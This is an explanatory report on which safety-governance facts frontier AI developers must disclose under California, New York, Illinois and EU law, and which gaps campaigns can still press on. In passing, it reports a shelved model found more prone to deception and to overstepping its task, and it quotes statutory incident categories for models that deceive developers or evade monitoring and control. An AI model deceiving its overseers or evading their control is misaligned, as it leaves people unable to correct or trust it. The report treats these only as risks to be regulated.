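# What frontier AI developers must disclose about their governance by law, and what campaigns still have to ask for

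## Governance disclosure and how part of it became law

Governance disclosure is information about who makes safety decisions at a company that builds advanced AI, what powers those people hold, who appoints and removes them, and what they have decided. Until 2025, the largest AI companies mostly disclosed this information voluntarily. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made part of it mandatory, and campaigners still ask for the rest.

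Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the act's governance duties apply only to large frontier developers.

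Outsiders cannot always tell which developers have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 was tracking only three models above that level, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The list has no models from Anthropic or Google, probably because developers publish so little about their training runs. The threshold may also change, because California has to review its definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists verifiability by outsiders among the factors in the review.

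### Governance bodies and the documents that describe them

A governance body is any board, board committee, trust, foundation or internal advisory group with a stated role in a developer's safety decisions. OpenAI has several layers of them. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, described the arrangement the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, technically controls a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns). A four-person Safety and Security Committee reviews the release of new systems. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but can only observe the for-profit board's meetings.

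Other bodies with similar names have different kinds of members. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of four company officers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Officers ordinarily answer to the chief executive, whose launch they might have to stop, whereas directors appoint the chief executive. A reader therefore learns little from the word "board" in a company's document without knowing who sits on the board and who can remove them.

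Most of what outsiders can learn about a developer's governance comes from four kinds of document. The safety framework sets out how the developer will test for severe risks, what it will do at each level of risk, and who is responsible. The system card is published with a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. The company charter, the legal document that creates the corporation, usually determines who elects the directors and therefore who can ultimately replace the people on a safety committee. (Some companies also use "charter" for a mission statement, which has no such force.) The whistleblowing policy sets out whom employees can alert and how they are protected. It matters for governance because a board can act only on problems it hears about, and managers who want to ship a product don't always report them.

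### Why outsiders want to know

A safety body may exist on paper but be unable to stop a release, and OpenAI's committee is hard to judge from outside. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. O'Brien described a panel that can halt releases. Kolter told him that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Halting a release, delaying one jointly with the board, and requesting a delay are different powers, and a committee that could only make requests might be refused whenever it mattered. The three phrasings may well be loose descriptions of one arrangement, but outsiders would need the committee's governing documents, not just an interview, to know.

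Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. A yes or no would reveal almost nothing of what anyone said, though confidentiality deserves some weight because committee members speak more freely when they don't expect to read their words in the press. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or could turn out to be just "words on paper", and that nobody outside knew yet which it would be.

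Scoring the published documents does not resolve this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' frameworks criterion by criterion, gave G42 90% for having a dedicated risk committee of managers, 75% for its protocol for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, and 0% for naming an owner for each key risk. The 90% is based on a sentence in G42's own framework about what its board "shall" do. That grade is fair for the document, but it doesn't show whether the board has ever delayed anything.

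In a more recent case, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, publicly explained that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than its predecessors, and was more inclined to overstep its task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision and argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Governance disclosure concerns the narrower question of whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the cancellation, endorsed it, or heard about it afterwards. Jain's reasons are about the model's behavior, so they don't show which of these happened.

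### From promises to statutes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and companies began publishing them voluntarily that September. On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists "accountable governance structures" among the commitments.

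In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments, including those on governance. They could withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They were to share details too sensitive for the public with trusted parties such as the company's home government. Each company decided for itself how far the exceptions reached, and the text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report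 on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement and added that regulation would have to accompany them.

Signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, but kept the promise unevenly. Ten months after that deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with a published framework. They include ten of the original sixteen signatories, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. All twelve frameworks address accountability, though METR sets a low bar by defining that element as *intentions* to set up internal and external oversight. Only nine give conditions for halting a deployment. The exceptions are the frameworks from Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA.

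California's SB 1047 would have placed obligations on developers, computing cluster operators and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked three senior academics and policy figures to lead a study of what the state should do.

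*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on June 17, 2025, proposed an approach called "trust but verify". The state would rely on developers' expertise, since they know the most about their own models, and have them publish what they do. Independent evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would provide a check on what they publish. The case for these independent checks came partly from history. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company's public statements treated such projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues used this example to show what can happen when an industry alone holds the evidence on its own risks, and did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

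They also had figures on how little the public could see. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave major developers average disclosure scores of 47% on risks, 31% on measures against those risks, and 15% on a model's effects once in use.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that any disclosure policy has to settle both what a company should disclose and to whom. They thought policy should often favor the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice harm, but they accepted that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor. They described transparency as a means to other goals, and often an insufficient one without verification. They responded to the charge of "transparency washing", the idea that publishing documents can take the place of real change, by arguing that public disclosure makes accountability much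 more likely if there are clear standards and a concrete plan for using the information. They also noted that American courts are more likely to uphold a compelled disclosure when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A list of committee members fits that description much better than an assessment of whether the committee is independent.

The areas they singled out for more disclosure were data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before deployment, and downstream impact. These did not include who makes decisions inside the company.

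Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). California Assembly staff described the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, and as much narrower than SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The voluntary Code of Practice, which spells out the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, followed in July 2025.

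The California legislature stopped relying on promises because, as the opening of SB 53 states, not all developers were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". It then required mostly a stricter version of what the better companies already did. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and more demanding ones failed. This helps to explain why the new laws contain little on governance. The voluntary frameworks covered tests and thresholds in detail but had comparatively little on who could overrule whom, and SB 53 gives "internal governance practices" one line in a list of ten topics. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the California law, notes that there is still no settled answer on how detailed the frameworks should be.

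### Five possible answers

An ask is a specific request that a campaign makes of a developer. Before making one, a campaign needs to know whether the law already requires what it is asking for. There are five possible answers, and the examples all come from SB 53. Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

| Answer | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published in full | Anyone can read the item itself, in the detail the ask calls for | A large frontier developer must post its safety framework on its website |
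| Published in general terms | Anyone can read a description, but the developer largely chooses how much detail to give | The framework must describe how the developer approaches "internal governance practices" |
| Filed with a government but not public | An agency receives the item, and the public has no right to see it | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use go to Cal OES and are exempt from the state's public records law |
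| Must exist inside the company but need be neither filed nor published | The developer must have it, and can keep it to itself | A large frontier developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers |
| Not required | The law imposes no duty on the point | The charter of a safety committee, or a record of the times management overruled it |

A campaign's request is redundant only if the law already requires the same developer to disclose the same details to the same audience. If the law requires only a general description, a campaign can still ask for specifics. If the information goes to Cal OES, a campaign can still ask the developer to publish it, but should expect the developer to reply that the legislature deliberately made it confidential.

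A document "published in full" under SB 53 may still contain redactions. The developer can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Most real asks also have to be split into parts before they can be compared with the law. If a campaign wants a developer to "be open about its safety committee", the published framework will probably mention the committee, in as much detail as the developer chooses, but the developer doesn't have to publish the committee's charter. If a member of the safety staff uses the anonymous channel to report that managers are endangering the public by ignoring the committee, the company must share the report at least quarterly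 with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses, and can lawfully stop there. The legal requirements also depend on the company. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, has no duty under SB 53 to publish a framework, so an ask that would be redundant for OpenAI could be well worth making to that developer.

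## What California, New York and Illinois require

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 came first. New York then amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, and Illinois borrowed from both and added a yearly independent audit. At the start of December 2026, only SB 53 was in force. The RAISE Act and part of the Illinois act take effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits start a year later. SB 53 needs the closest reading because much of the other two laws repeats it word for word.

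### Companies and risks that SB 53 covers

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and let safety staff report dangers without retaliation. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, include summaries of their risk assessments in each model's report, send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use, and run an anonymous reporting channel.

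The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue them under it, for up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million that publishes no report breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause.

The framework deals only with catastrophic risk. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot's effect on a vulnerable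 teenager falls outside the definition, so SB 53 doesn't require a developer to describe any work its safety committee does on that subject.

### The ten topics of the framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, which section 22757.12(a) lists:

1. incorporating national, international and industry standards;
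2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively internally;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) against theft and tampering;
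8. recognizing critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes";
10. judging and controlling the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The fourth topic is the review that forms part of a decision to deploy a model. The framework must describe the review, but it doesn't have to name the reviewer, and the reviewer doesn't need the power to stop anything. If a company's chief executive reads a summary of the test results and then decides alone, the company could describe exactly that. The topic also covers decisions to use a model "extensively" inside the company, which matters because a developer may use a model for its own research long before any outsider can try it. The legislature didn't define "extensively", so developers can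 decide for themselves what counts, and readers learn very little from a framework that repeats the word without giving a number of users or a type of work.

A developer that hires no third-party evaluators can probably comply with the act by saying so in both documents. The report on each model must state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and that extent can be zero. On its own, the fifth topic could be read as a duty to use third parties, since a company can hardly describe how it approaches something it never does.

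The ninth topic is the only one that mentions governance. The words "these processes" tie it to the other nine, so a developer must describe only the practices that make sure staff carry out the framework. These include a committee that checks each launch against the framework, but not the right of a nonprofit parent or a trust to replace the company's directors, unless the developer relies on that right to enforce the framework. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to know who controls the company.

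### How much detail "approaches" demands

Suppose that a developer writes the following under the ninth topic:

> We maintain internal governance practices appropriate to the risks of our models. Senior leaders oversee this framework's implementation, and the relevant teams work together to make sure its processes are followed. We review these practices periodically.

Another developer might write:

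> The head of safety is responsible for carrying out this framework and reports to the chief executive. Before we deploy a frontier model, or give more than 200 employees access to it, the head of safety signs a written finding that the assessments are complete and the mitigations are adequate. The safety committee, made up of three directors who are not employees, receives the finding at least five working days before the launch and can block the launch by majority vote. Only the full board can overrule the committee, in a recorded vote. The board appoints and can remove the committee's members.

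The second paragraph plainly complies and goes beyond what SB 53 requires. The case for the first is that the law uses the loose verb "approaches", and a company that leaves implementation to its senior leaders has described its approach, however thinly. The legislature also listed particulars when it wanted them, including even the languages a model supports in the report on each model. It gave no such list for governance practices, so a court could infer that it meant to leave their content to the developer.

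The vague first paragraph arguably doesn't meet the definition of a framework, which is "documented technical and organizational protocols". A protocol has to be something a person can follow, and nobody could follow that paragraph because it doesn't say who does what or when. The duty to comply with the framework would also mean little if the framework contained nothing a company could fail to do. The legislature found that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary and instructed courts to construe the act liberally.

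These arguments would be strong against a framework that was vague throughout, but they are weaker against a single vague paragraph in an otherwise detailed document, where the Attorney General would be suing over one topic in ten. The first paragraph would probably pass in California.

The first paragraph is also safer for the company, because hardly any conduct could breach it. If the second developer's committee receives a finding three days before a launch instead of five, the developer has failed to comply with its own framework, which is a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to cut the details that a campaign would want to read, and a developer asked for more detail may well cite legal exposure and refuse.

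The permitted grounds for redaction include trade secrets and security but not embarrassment or the privacy of board discussions, so a developer would struggle to justify redacting a committee's membership. But the developer has to justify only what it redacts, so it doesn't have to explain details it never included in the framework.

### Changes to the framework and reports on each model

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. When it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The second developer above would probably have to justify removing the committee's power to block launches, but a developer that never mentioned such a power could remove it without disclosing the change.

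A company can publish a changed framework up to 30 days after making the change. It might remove the committee's power on March 1, launch a model on March 5 over the committee's objection, and publish the new framework on March 31. Whether the launch complied would depend on which version of the framework bound the company on March 5, which the act doesn't specify. A campaign concerned about this should ask for advance notice of changes.

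A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic information such as a website, a way for people to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of its framework for that model. It can put all of this in a system card.

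The item on other steps is more useful to people interested in governance than the rest of the report. If the framework says a committee reviews every launch, the developer has to summarize that review for each model, because it is a step taken to fulfill the framework. The developer could write only that the model "completed our internal review process", but that would still be a public statement that the review took place. SB 53 prohibits a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. The prohibition also covers interviews and blog posts, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

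Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model cancelled before release never gets a report, so readers see only the launches that a safety committee allowed. If OpenAI never offered GPT-6.1 Astra to outside users, SB 53 did not require it to publish anything about how it decided to shelve the model.

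### What Cal OES receives

Under SB 53, Cal OES receives two kinds of information, both exempt from California's public records law. The first is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models, due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" set by the developer. Because the duty covers *any* assessment, a company that carried out none in a quarter would have nothing to send, but it would have to reconcile that with what its framework says about internal use.

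The second is a report of each critical safety incident, which every frontier developer must file within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury that follows from stolen model weights. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

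The reporting form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. It has no field for who inside the company knew, who decided how to respond, or whether a governance body was told. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. That report may show how often incidents happen, but it won't identify the companies.

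### What only has to exist inside the company

The anonymous channel for safety staff is entirely internal. Each quarter, the company must give its officers and directors the reports and its responses, and each month it must update the person who made a report on the investigation. It does not have to tell outsiders how many reports it received or whether its directors discussed them. The Attorney General will publish only anonymized totals of the employee reports that reach that office, also starting in 2027.

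The quarterly reports must go to the officers and directors "of the large frontier developer", and that wording matters at companies with more than one board. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is only an observer on the for-profit board. If the for-profit corporation is the developer under SB 53, the act doesn't entitle him to see the reports. OpenAI may well show them to him anyway. A campaign could reasonably ask whether it does, since the answer wouldn't reveal anything about any employee.

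The protection applies only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out most engineers and all outside contractors, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees. Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or campaigners. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

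A detailed framework widens this protection. The act protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the act by the developer, and failing to comply with the framework is a violation. Suppose managers launch a model without showing it to the safety committee. If the framework requires the committee to review every launch, an employee can report a violation without having to show that the model is dangerous. If the framework says only that senior leaders oversee implementation, the employee has to rely on the danger, which is much harder to establish with the information one employee has.

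### The audit duty that California dropped

A July 2025 amendment to SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo independent audits, but the requirement was removed before the bill passed. *Artificial intelligence models*, a California Legislature analysis of the bill after the Assembly's amendments of September 5, 2025, describes published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, but not audits. The analysis lists Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors.

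The deletion weakens any claim that SB 53 already requires outside verification, because a court asked to read that duty into the topic on third parties would see that the legislature had considered an express one and removed it. It also leaves California without the verification half of "trust but verify", the approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to the governor. Apart from whistleblowers, nobody outside the company has a right under SB 53 to see the records behind a framework unless the Attorney General sues. A campaign that asks a developer for an independent audit is therefore asking for more than California law requires, and it should expect the developer to cite the deletion in reply.

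### What New York changes

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to rewrite it. Her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, mentions incident reports within 72 hours and published frameworks with standardized criteria. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that this version defines large developers by revenue rather than computing, so the threshold now matches California's $500 million.

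New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics as California, but requires the framework to describe "in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each one. A company can describe its approach by stating attitudes and principles, but to describe in detail how it handles something, it has to set out what people do. The vague paragraph above would probably fail this test because it contains no detail.

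The effect may reach beyond New York, because developers have little reason to maintain a separate framework for each state, and a developer that publishes a single document will have to meet the stricter standard. From January 2027, a campaign can quote the New York wording to complain that a governance section is empty, even if the company is headquartered in San Francisco. But "in detail" still applies to the same ten topics, and New York doesn't require developers to publish a committee's charter, its votes or the rules for removing its members.

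A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the act. It can make rules, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency. The examples given are information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. A rule on governance disclosure would go further than any of these, but the list is expressly open-ended. California gave Cal OES no power this broad. Campaigners could use the office's rulemaking to make governance disclosure mandatory without a new statute, and few people outside the industry will be paying attention when it writes its first rules.

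New York also requires a corporate filing that California does not. Before a large frontier developer can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the preceding five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so in most cases the list will be empty. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

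Ownership is only a partial guide to control, so a trust that can elect directors but has no substantial stake in the company might not appear on the list. The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed. This will help outsiders identify large frontier developers, which they can't always do under SB 53.

The act neither requires the office to publish the ownership lists nor makes them confidential. It exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from New York's freedom of information law but has no such exemption for the disclosure statements. A member of the public could therefore request one, although the company might object under the general exemptions for commercial information.

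New York's act requires no audit and has no whistleblower clause, which leaves safety staff there with whatever protection general employment law gives them.

### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The framework duty follows California's looser wording ("describes how the large frontier developer approaches") and begins on January 1, 2028. The audit duty begins on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

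The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes away.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the report to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. No other provision in the three states comes as close to addressing whether the people in charge of safety have real power. An auditor who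 found that a product manager could overrule the head of safety would have to take that into account, and the public might read about it.

The wording refers to "personnel", which clearly includes a head of safety but may not include a nonprofit's directors or the members of a trust. It also concerns responsibility for carrying out the framework, so an auditor could approve a well-staffed safety department without considering who can replace the board. The legislature set no standard for sufficient empowerment, so much will depend on how the first few auditors interpret the phrase. Campaigners could help by telling them what a serious assessment would cover.

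The developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving the report. The Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the act, also get the redacted copy and can ask for access to the report, but that access is subject to the same kinds of redaction. The first audits will cover compliance from 2028 and the act sets no deadline for finishing one, so the public may not see a report until late 2028 or later. A developer asked for an independent audit in 2027 can't yet say that Illinois law covers it.

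Illinois otherwise combines the other two laws. Like New York, it has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requires an ownership filing that developers must renew every year. Like California, it protects covered employees and requires an anonymous channel with quarterly reports to officers and directors. It leaves out California's provisions on attorney's fees and the burden of proof. It requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which will make it easier to compare companies. The whistleblower rules have no separate start date, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives January 1, 2027, as the act's general effective date.

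| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics | How the developer "approaches" the same topics |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, with a redacted report published |
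| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing on owners | None | Every two years | Yearly |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, with attorney's fees | None | Yes, without attorney's fees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The agencies in New York and Illinois can separately charge a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

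### Whether Congress will replace the state laws

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that it is preempted. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can lead to lawsuits and put pressure on legislators. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework that asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws with a national standard.

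Congress has since produced several proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft dated June 2 (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covers topics from cybersecurity to AI literacy, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged its rules for frontier models the most important part for many companies. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers.

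The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but recommended against passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would require risk-management frameworks, model cards, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers. In a summary described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its sponsors present uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care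 on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of this was close to becoming law that month. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. One of them contained transparency, incident-reporting and audit requirements for developers of advanced AI, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. The state laws therefore look safe in the short run, but both parties' continued interest in a national standard makes it risky to rely on them for more than a year or two.

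Federal preemption could increase disclosure if the new law required published audits, which SB 53 doesn't. The danger is that Congress might override the states while requiring less publication than they do, for instance by letting developers submit their frameworks to a federal agency in confidence. New York's wording on detail and the Illinois assessment of "empowerment" would then no longer apply, possibly before either had produced any documents.

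Each state also lets a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent federal rule. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. Illinois treats a developer as complying with the whole act to the extent that it follows a designated federal rule. That rule must have equivalent incident reporting and audits, but the conditions don't include a public framework. A developer could try to use this route to stop publishing its framework in Illinois, even if Congress didn't preempt any state law.

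Cities can't fill such a gap. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois allows only the state to regulate frontier models. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, so a contract that required secrecy about a particular model could keep information from the public without any new federal law.

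## What EU law sends to the regulator and what reaches the public

The European Union gets more detail than California about how developers organize their safety decisions, but most of it goes only to the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. The detail comes mainly from the voluntary Code of Practice, because the AI Act contains almost nothing on governance.

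### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), these companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a detailed summary of their training content. The AI Office sees the technical documentation only if it asks. The training summary is public but does not cover governance.

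Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risk that only the most capable models pose and that could spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Unlike California's law, the Act has no revenue test. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission must publish a list of these models, so outsiders should eventually be able to see which models are covered.

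None of these duties mentions a board or a safety committee. The Act leaves the question of who is responsible for a risk to the Code, although a lawyer could argue that nobody can manage a risk without deciding this.

### How the Code of Practice works

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the Code can show that it meets the Act's duties by following it, and so avoid the work of proving compliance another way. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for those whose models have systemic risk. The experts who led its drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that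 campaigns on AI risk.

The official version of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office can therefore accept that a company has followed every measure in the Code and still question whether it has met its legal duties.

### Governance in the framework and the Model Report

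Signatories must write a safety framework that covers three aspects of governance. It must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. It must explain whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model. It must also explain how the company determines that an updated framework is "confirmed", which the Code's glossary defines as having received the approvals that the company's governance procedures require. Someone who read the whole framework should therefore learn who approves changes to it, a level of detail that SB 53 doesn't require.

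At least once every 12 months after a model goes on sale, the company must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. The assessment has to include every instance in which they didn't, and why. It may reveal more than any other document in the system about whether a safety process works. But under the Code, signatories have to send the AI Office only their frameworks and updates, not these assessments, so the office would have to ask for them.

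Before or at a model's launch, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards. The report must contain a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable and "a description of how the decision to proceed" was made. It must also state whether and how outside evaluators' findings informed the decision.

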